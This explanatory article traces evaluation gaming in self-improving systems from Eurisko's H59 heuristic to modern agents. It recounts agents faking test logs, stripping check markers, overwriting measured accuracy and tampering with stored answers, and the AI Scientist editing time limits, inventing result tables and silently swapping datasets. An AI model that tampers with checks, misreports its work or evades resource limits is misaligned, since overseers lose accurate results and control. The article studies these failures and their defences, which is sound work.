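# Self-improving systems that game their own evaluation, from Eurisko to modern coding agents

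## What does it mean for a self-improving system to game its evaluation?

A self-improving system is a program that changes some part of itself, scores the result, and keeps the changes that score well. It games its evaluation when its score rises without the improvement the score is meant to measure. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to write a C compiler and instead wrote a 2,900-line table of stored answers. The table passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the hidden tests. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

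That agent was working on a compiler. A self-improving system runs the same cycle on its own code, proposing changes, scoring them and keeping those that score well.

### The parts of the loop

A self-improvement loop has four parts. A proposer suggests a change. An evaluator scores the changed version. The evaluator can be a test suite, a benchmark script, a rule for assigning credit, a language model or a person. A selection rule determines which versions to build on, based on their scores. An archive stores earlier versions, and the next change starts from one of them.

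*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own Python code, and all four are easy to see in it. An agent from the archive reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes one new feature and writes that feature into its own code. A coding benchmark then scores the resulting offspring. The selection rule favours parents with high scores and few existing offspring, though any agent in the archive can still be selected.

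Most current systems consist of a large language model and a harness (also called a scaffold), the code around the model that handles its prompts, tools, memory and search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent at time *t* as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the harness, which it divides into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Any of these can change. The paper defines a step of self-improvement as a lasting change to θ or Σ based on a learning signal that the agent produced by running, but the definition doesn't require that signal to be accurate.

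For gaming, the important question is whether the system can edit its evaluator, selection rule or archive. Zhang and colleagues let their agents edit their own code but kept the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents fixed. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two nested loops, of which only the inner one can be edited. The inner agent works on research tasks, and an outer agent can rewrite how it searches, what it remembers and which of its solutions it submits. A fixed rule keeps whichever inner agent has the best grade so far.

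*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) divides the loop more finely, into execution, evaluation, selection, recording and propagation. Propagation is whatever carries versions and records into the next round. This division is useful because an edit at any of these steps can make a version look better than it is. In the paper's example, a change consists mostly of harmless edits but includes two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it to disk. The test itself may be sound, since the false number enters only at the recording step. The paper also points out that this is worse in a self-improving system than in a single task, because later versions inherit the edit. A false score can win a version more offspring, which then carry the code that produced the score.

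### The proxy score and the real aim

The proxy score is the number that the loop selects on, and the real aim is the improvement that the designers want that number to track. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes, for example, how user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing unit tests stands in for working code. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish, for agents that learn from rewards, the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives.

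In a self-improving system, the proxy can be two steps removed from the aim. Zhang and colleagues want an agent that gets better at improving itself, but they measure its success on coding benchmarks. They explicitly assume that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and that better coding indicates a better ability to self-modify. Either assumption could fail while the score keeps rising.

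A self-improving system games its evaluation when it raises a proxy score without making the improvement that score is meant to measure. The literature also calls this reward hacking, objective hacking or specification gaming. Gaming in this sense doesn't imply intention, although some of these names suggest it. Variation and selection are enough to produce it. If one random edit in a hundred happens to inflate the score, the selection rule keeps that edit, even if nothing in the system aimed for that result. Rogero says simple early learning algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, as with the virtual boat that circled to collect bonus items instead of finishing its race.

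A more capable agent also doesn't need to be told to cheat. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) gives designers the rule that any available action that can raise the score is part of the effective task, regardless of the task description. Some agents leave written reasoning that reads like a plan to cheat, but one can establish gaming without deciding how far to trust that reasoning. Wang and colleagues require that an auditor be able to classify an edit from the observable difference between the system before and after the change, without reference to the model's intent.

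### The gap between visible and held-out scores

The simplest measure of gaming needs two sets of tests. The system works against the visible set. The held-out set stays out of its sight, and the designers use it only to check the result. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as:

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Suppose a system's newest version passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones. The visible score overstates that version's performance on unseen tests by 35 percentage points.

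The gap between visible and held-out test scores means little if the held-out tests add new requirements. SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks, addresses this by basing both sets of tests on one written specification. For a database, the visible tests check each type of query feature separately, while the held-out tests combine several features in a single query, as the specification says users will. A reference solution passes both sets, so a program that meets the specification should show no gap.

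A large gap between scores on the visible and held-out tests shows that something failed to carry over, but not why. One agent's database in SpecBench passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points, and Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate. The agent had written a separate handler for each feature. Every handler worked, but they had no shared record of tables and columns to use when a query needed two handlers at once. A human programmer in a hurry could produce the same thing. The compiler made of stored answers had a larger gap, 97 points, but we can't tell from the size of a gap alone where honest failure ends and gaming begins.

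In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked the measure against human review of the code. They gave coding agents hard programming problems and withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced six solutions (a count calculated from the paper's percentages) that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. One of the six was clear cheating, three were heuristics, which work for many inputs without solving the general problem, and two were legitimate attempts. Legitimate code failed hidden tests when it missed an edge case or ran too slowly on a large input.

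The method also missed some cheating solutions. Three more heuristic solutions showed no gap because the problem's test cases were badly distributed, which let them pass both sets. Two other cheating solutions failed the visible tests too, so the method counted them as ordinary wrong answers. These are small numbers from one agent, but they are enough to show that a gap is a reason to read the code and cannot replace reading it.

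Ordinary overfitting is another innocent source of gaps in self-improving systems. A loop that tunes a harness for many rounds on the same tasks will tend to produce a harness suited to those tasks in particular. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that harnesses from such a search generalised poorly to held-out tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The search also failed to beat the much simpler policy of using more computation on each task.

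That last comparison matters because extra computation can raise the visible and held-out scores together, leaving the gap near zero even though the design is no better than before. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) therefore splits a measured gain into detected overfitting, the effect of extra computation, and a remainder. It treats the remainder only as an upper limit on the real improvement, which seems appropriately cautious.

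### Five failures that reports often merge

Accounts of gaming tend to run together five failures that work by different routes:

- Exploiting a weak test. The evaluator runs as its designers built it, and bad work gets through. In one loop in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an LLM judge (a language model used as an evaluator) gave heavy weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation came wrapped in them.
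- Claiming credit for others' work. The achievement is real and the wrong component gets the points, as when a rule in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of the early 1980s that revised its own rules, took credit for other rules' discoveries.
- Evaluator tampering. The system changes the evaluator or the records it reads, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers that its designers used to check it.
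- Evading a resource limit. The system obtains more time or computation than its designers allowed. The usual example is the AI Scientist, an automated research program from the company Sakana AI, which features in the news story *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime* (2024).
- Feeding oneself false evidence. The system produces a false record and then relies on it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a log of passing unit tests it had never run; the log stayed in its context, and the agent later treated its code changes as tested.

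The distinctions matter mostly because the problems need different fixes. If a system exploits a weak test, the fix is a better test. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes gaming a reward model (a learned evaluator) as solvable in principle by improving the model, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the model. Even a good test offers no protection if the system can overwrite the result.

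Misplaced credit is an error in the system's records, and further testing of the discoveries won't reveal it because the discoveries are genuine. When a system evades a resource limit, the longer run may produce a better result, but that result can't be fairly compared with those of versions that kept to the limit. Srikanth and colleagues guard against this in AIDE² by giving every agent the same dollar budget per task, covering both the model's tokens and the cost of running its solutions, so that a higher grade has to come from a better method. False evidence damages the system's own later decisions, even if the official score doesn't change.

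Some real cases are hard to classify. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also reports agents that found old result files in their workspace and copied out the expected answer. Because they altered nothing, this belongs with weak tests, although the weakness was in the file permissions rather than the questions. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent may alter the reward function, or it may alter the information the function receives, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. They regard the second kind as a special variety of gaming. For self-improving systems, it makes more sense to count both as evaluator tampering, because both are prevented in practice by keeping the checking code and the records it reads where the system cannot write to them.

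### Three degrees of self-judgement

How many of these routes are open to a system depends on who judges it. At one extreme, the evaluator is fixed and outside the system, which can neither edit nor replace it. AIDE² is close to a pure example. Its inner agent sees public scores while it works, and a private evaluation then scores the solutions it submits. The outer loop accepts a rewrite of the agent only if its average private score across all tasks beats the best so far. *Self-Harness* (2026) likewise keeps the model, the evaluator and the benchmark protocol fixed while the harness changes.

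This arrangement prevents tampering as long as the separation holds, but a system can still exploit weak tests. *Self-Harness* concedes that the edits it accepted may still reflect failures peculiar to its benchmark. In AIDE², the private scores are hidden from the inner agent but not from the outer agent, which reads the grades of earlier versions and uses them to propose rewrites. Over many rounds, the loop as a whole therefore optimises against the private tests. Srikanth and colleagues accept that the grades alone cannot establish that the gains generalise, and they ran the resulting agents on four further benchmarks not used in selection.

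The next degree is an outside evaluator that the system can reach. The designers supply the judgement, but the system can edit the test files, the logs or the code that writes the logs. EvilGenie creates this situation on purpose by leaving the visible tests and the testing script in the agent's working directory. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that a capable enough agent could also degrade an evaluator without touching its code, by producing work that is harder to assess. The agent might then degrade the evaluator faster than the designers can improve it.

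In the extreme case, the system itself decides whether a change was an improvement or whether a task is complete. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats this verdict as another proxy that the system can game. Gaming is harder to detect here than with a reachable evaluator, because there is no second score to compare with the system's own. Unless someone outside supplies a held-out test, a loop that has stopped improving can produce the same self-assessment as one that is doing well.

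In self-judged improvement, the system either acts as its own judge or can alter the evaluator that decides what to keep. A single system can combine judgement it controls with judgement it doesn't. AIDE²'s inner agent chooses which of its solutions to submit, using a policy that can itself be rewritten, but the evaluator that then scores the submission is one it cannot alter. Eurisko was also a mixture, since it tested and revised its own rules while its human user interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, attribute much of Eurisko's practical success to that user.

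## How did Eurisko's rules inflate their own worth?

Eurisko was a program for discovering new concepts and new rules of thumb, or heuristics. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived it in 1976 as the successor to AM, which had started from elementary set theory and rediscovered arithmetic and the prime numbers. AM's heuristics never changed. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that AM's share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after about 200 discoveries, because heuristics that Lenat had written for sets gave poor guidance about numbers. So Lenat let Eurisko work on its heuristics too.

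*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the resulting cycle, in which heuristics guide every step. The program gathers data about its newest concepts, looks for regularities, tests conjectures and defines new terms. From time to time, it also uses hindsight to create a new heuristic, and heuristics guide that step too.

### Units, slots and the Worth number

Eurisko stored everything it knew in units, which are records with named slots. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of the unit for set union, which had an IsA slot listing the classes it belonged to and a Worth slot holding the number 650. Worth ran from 0 to 1000.

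Some units had two such numbers. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had a Worth of 100, which rated how useful the gun was on a ship, and a MyWorth of 400, which rated how useful the unit had been to Eurisko as a piece of data. Both started at 500. Worth fell because simulated ships could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless, and MyWorth fell because Eurisko spent time on unproductive analogies with other weapons.

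Another slot, MyCreator, held the name of the person who had typed in the unit or the heuristic that had created it. According to Johnson, this slot held Lenat's name in every unit when the war-game experiments began, and the names of heuristics gradually appeared in more of the units. A heuristic could use the slot to look for patterns in everything that another heuristic had produced.

The most relevant design choice was to make each heuristic a unit. Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules. A heuristic that could generalise a mathematical concept could generalise another heuristic, or itself, by making the same edits to the same kinds of slot. About half of Eurisko's own functions also had units, as did its main control loop, so that the program could monitor and change its own behaviour.

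A log of a run on 20 March 1981, which Lenat (1981) kept among his files, shows how Eurisko used its Worth numbers. When the heuristic H1 proposed a task, the program set the task's priority to the average of H1's Worth and that of the concept in question. It also attached a line marked "CreditTo" that named H1. Another heuristic, H2, ran after each task that had produced new units. It looked up the units' creators, found any whose products had never been used, and deleted those with a Worth of 175 or less. A high Worth therefore raised the priority of the tasks a heuristic proposed and protected the heuristic from deletion by H2.

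The log also shows some circularity. When H1 made a conjecture, the conjecture became a unit with its own Worth. Eurisko calculated that number from H1's Worth, the Worth of the concept, and a measure of how often the concept had given good results. Ordinary gains in Worth seem to have been small. H1's Worth was 705 in task 143 and 707 in task 151.

### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko made, and its Worth climbed quickly to 999. Lenat says that he and his colleagues examined it with some excitement but could not work out what was so good about it. When they watched it run, they saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared.

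Lenat gives no formula for how credit turned into Worth in this case, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose that each time Eurisko records a valuable conjecture, every heuristic on the list of discoverers moves a tenth of the way from its present Worth to 1000:

new Worth = Worth + 0.1 × (1000 − Worth)

Suppose also that one heuristic finds one valuable conjecture in every ten, while a second finds none but adds its name to all the valuable ones. Both start with a worth of 500.

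| Valuable conjectures recorded | Worth of the honest heuristic | Worth of the name-adding heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 550 | 826 |
| 20 | 595 | 939 |
| 60 | 734 | 999 |

Making discoverers share the credit doesn't help much. If the two heuristics named on a conjecture each get half the usual step, the name-adding heuristic still reaches a worth of 977 after 60 conjectures. The heuristic that did the work ends at 632 instead of 734, because half its credit goes to the name-adding one.

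The toy scheme doesn't test whether a heuristic made a difference. One could delete the heuristic, run the program again and count the valuable conjectures. Removing H59 should not have lowered the count. But this test takes one extra run for each heuristic, and a run of Eurisko could last all night.

Johnson, who interviewed Lenat, gives a slightly different account, in which the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into their MyCreator slots. The two accounts probably describe the same operation, because conjectures were units too. Johnson also says the rule "had learned how to cheat", which suggests more than either account supports.

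Lenat doesn't say which edit produced H59, but the March 1981 log shows ordinary mutation changing the same kinds of record. In task 153, Eurisko made a variant of H1 by changing one name in its code, and the variant's credit line then named a different heuristic, H1-2. In task 143, it made another variant by changing the Worth slot from 705 to 291. The early changes to Worth in the log all happen to lower it. Still, Eurisko edited its scores and credit records like everything else, and Worth then favoured whichever edits happened to attract credit.

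H59 combines two of the five failures described earlier, misplaced credit and evaluator tampering. As far as Lenat's description shows, it entered a false name into the credit calculation without changing the calculation itself.

### The protected layer

Eurisko's heuristics could have rewritten any code added to check that a heuristic had really contributed before its name went on the list. Lenat writes that it was "particularly difficult to prevent this generic type of finessing" because the rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. The word "generic" suggests that he had more than one rule in mind, though H59 is the only one he describes.

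The heuristics' access to code also caused trouble unrelated to scoring. While exploring Lisp, the programming language it ran in, Eurisko arrived at the concept of atoms, Lisp's basic indivisible objects. It could then wreck its own environment by overwriting part of them, and Lenat found this hard to stop as well.

Lenat eventually responded to H59 by adding a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Designers of self-improving systems now separate their evaluators in the same way. He doesn't say what he put in the protected layer, or whether any heuristic found a way around it. To stop H59, the layer must have controlled how names got onto the list of discoverers. If it had protected only the code that calculated Worth, the false entries would have stayed on the list, and the code would have kept rewarding them even though it was working correctly.

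The layer went against the spirit of Eurisko's design, in which everything was open to revision, but it probably did little harm. Lenat had represented the control loop as units so that the program could improve it, and he admits that its attempts had always produced bugs.

### Two bad rules that did not last

Eurisko's ordinary evaluation could catch a bad heuristic. The program had used one heuristic, H12, many times, and another heuristic was to try generalising anything with such a record of success. Heuristics had a quick test for whether they might be relevant to a task, followed by a slower test for whether they were. H12's quick test was a list of conditions joined by AND. To generalise H12, Eurisko replaced the AND with OR and called the result H12'.

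Lenat reports that H12' passed the quick test much more often than before but the slower test no more often. The new quick test wasn't noticeably faster to run, so the change had gained nothing. Eurisko detected this and deleted H12'. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a condition, another was never to generalise the quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Because most were likely to be wrong or too broad, Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and kept records of how well they worked. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

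H12' had the same access to the code as H59, but only H59 altered the evidence used to judge it. Eurisko judged H12' on how often it was relevant and how long its test took, and H12' altered neither figure. Eurisko judged H59 at least partly on a list of names that H59 itself was writing. The ordinary evaluation was good enough for bad rules that didn't alter their own evidence. If a mutation had made H12' overwrite its own relevance count, it might well have survived too.

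Lenat calls the other case the stranger of his two bugs. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", a heuristic arose for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. It was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to pick it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the purge.

This case wasn't gaming, since the heuristic gained no score and was itself deleted. It does show that one bad rule could threaten the whole archive of learned heuristics. Lenat credits luck for the archive's survival, and he seems right, because in a different order of deletion the rule would have removed much of the archive before removing itself. A version that exempted itself would not have been stopped this way. Johnson also mentions useless mutant heuristics that did little except trigger themselves, which trapped the program in an infinite loop.

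### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success came from exploiting the rules of Traveller, a science-fiction war game, and in this case Lenat wanted it to exploit them. The game's national tournament gave each player an imaginary trillion credits to design a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 units describing weapons, damage and other parts of the game. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design heuristics.

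Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 large ships, each built around one huge gun. The game's designers had reached a similar design with their own computer model. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about five, but it had enough ships to withstand the losses. After five exchanges the enemy had nothing left. Eurisko won the tournament, and most of its opponents gave up within a round or two.

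Many of the fleet's advantages came from quirks in the rules. In Lenat's clearest example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. A crew of exactly 100 would have fallen to 10.

Another quirk decided the final. Eurisko's fleet included one tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. Lenat pointed out to his opponent that if the battle went badly, he could leave that ship in the front line, withdraw and repair all the others, and repeat this as often as he needed. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

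The organisers then changed the rules and, among other things, prohibited repairs. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet that was mostly very fast and completely unarmoured. Many of the 1981 designs were useless by then, but some of the general heuristics still held, such as the advice to choose a design just short of the extreme. Lenat did not enter a third time. Johnson quotes him as saying that the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

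Lenat acknowledges that Eurisko had found loopholes and anomalies with little application to real naval design. He didn't mind, because his goal was to win. The proxy score and his real aim were the same, so carrying 101 people on a ship that needed 99 wasn't gaming in the sense used so far. It would have been if he had wanted to learn how to build warships. The organisers presumably wanted plausible fleets and good contests, so they had reason to see it as gaming.

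The tournaments also tested Eurisko with an evaluator it could not alter, which H59 never faced. The program could rewrite its heuristics and, in principle, its simulation of the game, but not the referees' rules or its opponents' fleets. If Eurisko had inflated its results by corrupting the simulation, its fleet should have lost at the tournaments. The two wins are therefore the best evidence that its improvement in this domain was real.

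It's less clear who was responsible for the improvement. By the time of the paper, Eurisko had run for 1,300 hours on the game. Lenat left it running overnight and checked the results each morning, after roughly 12 hours of machine time, which implies about a hundred inspections. He weeded out heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The program produced all the innovative designs. Lenat recognised the value of some when the program didn't, and removed errors that would have wasted a great deal of time.

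The 60/40 split is a rough estimate with no method behind it. Even if the true figures were reversed, the tournament fleets couldn't show how Eurisko would have developed if left to evaluate itself, because a person edited both the archive and the scores about once a day while the fleets were being designed.

### How good is the evidence?

The evidence for H59 is one paragraph by Lenat, the program's author, which gives no date for the episode, no listing of the rule and no record of how its Worth rose. Johnson's article adds details, but it relies on interviews with Lenat and so isn't independent evidence. There is also no count of how often such rules appeared, so the case supports only the claim that, at least once, a rule in a self-modifying program got a near-perfect score by taking credit for others' work.

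It is fairly believable that this happened at least once. Lenat was reporting a defect in his own program, in a paper meant to show that the program worked, and had little reason to invent it. The story also fits the system recorded in the 1981 log, where mutation could change credit lines, creators and Worth numbers.

H59 may not be typical. It was noticed because its Worth was almost the maximum, which made somebody curious about it. A heuristic that added its name to one good conjecture in five might have ended up with a respectable Worth and attracted no attention. Lenat could also have removed similar heuristics during his morning inspections without recognising what they did. If either happened, there were more cases than the published record shows, but how many more is unknown.

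Lenat's later recollections aren't a good substitute for records made at the time. A Hacker News commenter, jonoff, compared Johnson's 1984 description of the 1981 fleet as heavily armoured with a 2009 article in which Lenat remembered small ships with "absolutely no defense and no mobility". The 1982 fleet had no armour but was very fast, so Lenat's description doesn't quite match either fleet.

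In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown examined why his programs had seemed so successful. Their explanation centres on representation. AM made small changes to short pieces of Lisp, and because Lisp is close to mathematics, the results were often meaningful mathematical concepts. Lenat and Brown also ask "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. H59 raises a separate doubt about which rules get credit for those discoveries.

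When Lenat first let heuristics edit one another, the results were terrible, because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code that a random change would usually break. He and his program split the blocks among many specialised slots until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three, and useful new heuristics began to appear. It seems likely that the same change also made rules like H59 easier for Eurisko to find, because a rule needs very little code to add its own name to a slot when every slot has a name and a short entry.

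Later critics mostly criticized AM. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM's seeming promise "was not borne out", since no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Haase, who was building a successor to Eurisko at MIT, credited Lenat with going back to explain AM's problems when most projects in the field moved on. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to understand its successes and failures. The same complaint applies at least as strongly to H59. An obvious study would have been to run Eurisko many times with and without the protected layer and count the rules that gained worth by taking credit.

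For forty years, only Lenat could have done that. He kept Eurisko's source code private, and later in life he said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how a conversation in November 2023 led to the discovery of both programs in SAILDART, a public archive of old Stanford files. Lenat's files there were password-protected until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published instructions in *EURISKO* for running the recovered program in Medley Interlisp, a current version of the Lisp environment it was written for.

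Neither mentions H59, and nobody appears to have published a reproduction of it. As well as getting the program to start, a fair attempt would have to use a version of the code from before Lenat added the protected layer, and run it enough times to allow for the random choices that decide which mutations occur. It would also have to run without Lenat's intervention, since for most of the time Eurisko was in use he came in every morning and removed the rules he didn't like.

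## Did the AI Scientist really extend its own time limit?

The AI Scientist tried to lengthen the time limit on some of its experiments. No published account shows that it gained extra time, and its designers had probably asked it to edit the file it changed. Sakana AI released this automated research program in 2024 with researchers from Oxford and the University of British Columbia. *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a blog post from that year, quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg as saying that the misbehaviour sounded "very similar" to Eurisko's.

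### What the system could edit

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a small working program, such as one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and produces research papers for less than $15 each. A language model proposes ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and adds them to an archive. For each idea, a coding assistant called Aider edits the experiment script, and the pipeline runs it. If the script crashes or takes too long, the pipeline passes the error back to Aider, which can try up to four more times to fix the code. Aider also takes notes on the results, edits a plotting script and fills in the template for a conference paper. An automated reviewer, also a language model, then scores the paper.

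The system's job therefore included editing the experiment script, the plotting script and the paper, but not the reviewer, the prompts or the program that ran the experiments. However, Lu and colleagues admit to "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning that they did little to isolate the system's code from the rest of the machine, including these last three components.

"The AI Scientist: Towards Fully Automated Open-Ended Scientific Discovery" reports three problems. In one run, the system added a command that made the experiment script launch itself again, and the copies multiplied until somebody intervened. In another, it changed the script to save a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. In some cases, when an experiment ran over its time limit, the system tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster.

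On its web page, Sakana AI lists the relaunch and the time limit as "bloopers" and says that the system was modifying "its own execution script". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, adds that the limit went from two hours to four. In a screenshot that the company published, the system notes that run 2 timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposes modifying experiment.py to raise the limit or add a way to handle time-outs.

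None of these accounts gives a count of how often this happened. The system wrote hundreds of papers, and the accounts use only phrases such as "in some cases" and "occasionally".

### The correction

*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* reads the incidents as a case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to acquire resources. The user nostalgebraist disagreed in a comment under the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, after reading the code Sakana AI released.

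In the released code, Aider edits experiment.py, while a separate file runs experiment.py and enforces the time limit. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the system cannot change that second file. The edit in the screenshot compares the current time with a variable called og_t0, which appears in the timing code of the released experiment scripts but not in the code that enforces the limit. So the system apparently edited the experiment, as its instructions required, and those instructions never mentioned a time limit.

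The relaunch looks like a misunderstanding. Aider's prompt included the statement that "we will run the command" after each change, followed by an instruction in capitals that the change must use this command format. According to nostalgebraist, the system probably took this to mean that its change should run the command. The system also saved a terabyte of models, which was simply wasteful.

The correction is convincing about which file changed, especially since the system's note names experiment.py. Calling that file the system's "own execution script" is misleading because it suggests the system rewrote the program that controlled it.

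The correction can't establish whether the system broke a rule, because the released code may differ from the code used in those runs. The screenshots match none of the released logs, and none of the released experiment scripts has a time limit in the relevant place. An earlier script may have had one, possibly with a comment not to change it. Or the system may have written the time limit itself in a previous edit. nostalgebraist asked the developers for clarification on the project's GitHub page.

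Whether the edit worked depends on the same missing code. If the only limit was in the experiment script, doubling it would have given the experiment four hours. If the running program enforced the limit, as it does in the released code, it would have stopped the experiment after two hours regardless of the limit in the script. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, gives some support to the second possibility because it lists a limit of 7,200 seconds per experiment, the same figure as in the system's note.

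The main text of the *Nature* article doesn't mention the incidents. It lists dangerous experiments among the ethical concerns and calls for more research on keeping open-ended AI safe, but only in general terms. Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, retell the story. Their caption again describes edits to the system's "own execution scripts", but it places the relaunch command in "the experiment script". They also describe the setting as a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the minimal sandboxing of the 2024 paper. One of their stated aims was to verify their anecdotes. The developers could probably settle this case by publishing the experiment script from before the edit, along with the program that ran it.

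### Was it gaming?

At worst, the system tried to evade a resource limit. The edit did not raise any score, because the reviewer scores finished papers and a longer run would only have let an experiment finish and produce a genuine result.

A better example of gaming in Dharna and colleagues' collection comes from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that uses a language model to evolve code. One of the researchers recalls that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. This was evaluator tampering because it made a wrong answer count as right.

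The AI Scientist's designers had also more or less invited the edit, because their pipeline treated a time-out like a crash and asked Aider to fix the code. Raising the limit is one way to fix a time-out, though a lazy one. Another commenter on the LessWrong post compared the system to a junior engineer who lengthens a time-out to get a test to pass, and added that, whatever the reason, the result is still not what the designers wanted. That seems fair, though designers who want an agent to respect a limit should at least tell it to.

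The comparison with Eurisko is also weak because the AI Scientist was improving experiments, while its model, prompts and reviewer stayed the same. Its only part of a self-improvement loop was the archive of ideas, which could include review scores from earlier papers and so influence later proposals. Eurisko's H59 kept its false credit and rose to the top of the rankings, but nobody has reported that a longer time limit carried over from one AI Scientist project to the next.

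### Where the results were inflated

The 2024 paper contains better evidence of gaming than the time-limit incident. Its language-modelling experiments used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Lu and colleagues say that a few of the system's ideas "effectively cheat" by leaking information about later text into the prediction. This lowered the perplexity without making the model any better at predicting text it hadn't seen.

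The system also sometimes changed a metric and then compared the new number with a baseline measured the old way. An early prompt required it to always include ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes. When it had run none, it sometimes invented an entire table of results. To prevent this, the researchers told it to report only results it had observed.

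Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for such problems under controlled conditions. They studied two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, which explores a branching tree of experiments and uses a language model to choose which branches to pursue. Both systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepted or rejected strings of coloured shapes. The task was invented, so they could not have memorised the answers.

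Both systems chose between experiments partly by their test scores. The researchers took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score, and asked each system to choose again. They ran 200 trials per condition.

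| Candidate chosen | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 82% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 0% | 49% | 1% | 10% |

Choosing by test score inflates the reported result even if every number is genuine. Suppose that five methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and that the system tests each on 500 examples. The standard error of each score is about two percentage points:

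√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020

If the errors are independent, the highest of five scores will be about 1.16 standard errors too high on average. The system would report roughly 72.4% for a method whose true score is 70%. With 10,000 test examples, it would report only about 70.5% on average. The inflation is greatest when the test set is small or there are many candidates.

The 49% in the table shows how much weight the choosing model gave to test scores when it could see them, not the rate of false reporting. Luo and colleagues created the conflict between the scores by hand, and real candidates will seldom have scores that conflict so sharply. Designers can keep test scores from influencing the choice by hiding them until the system has made it.

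A second experiment found larger errors. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a legitimate method could score at most about 80% or 70%. Five of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported scores above that limit, and three reported 100%. The system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or a dataset of its own, rather than training on the test data, and the finished paper didn't always disclose the substitution.

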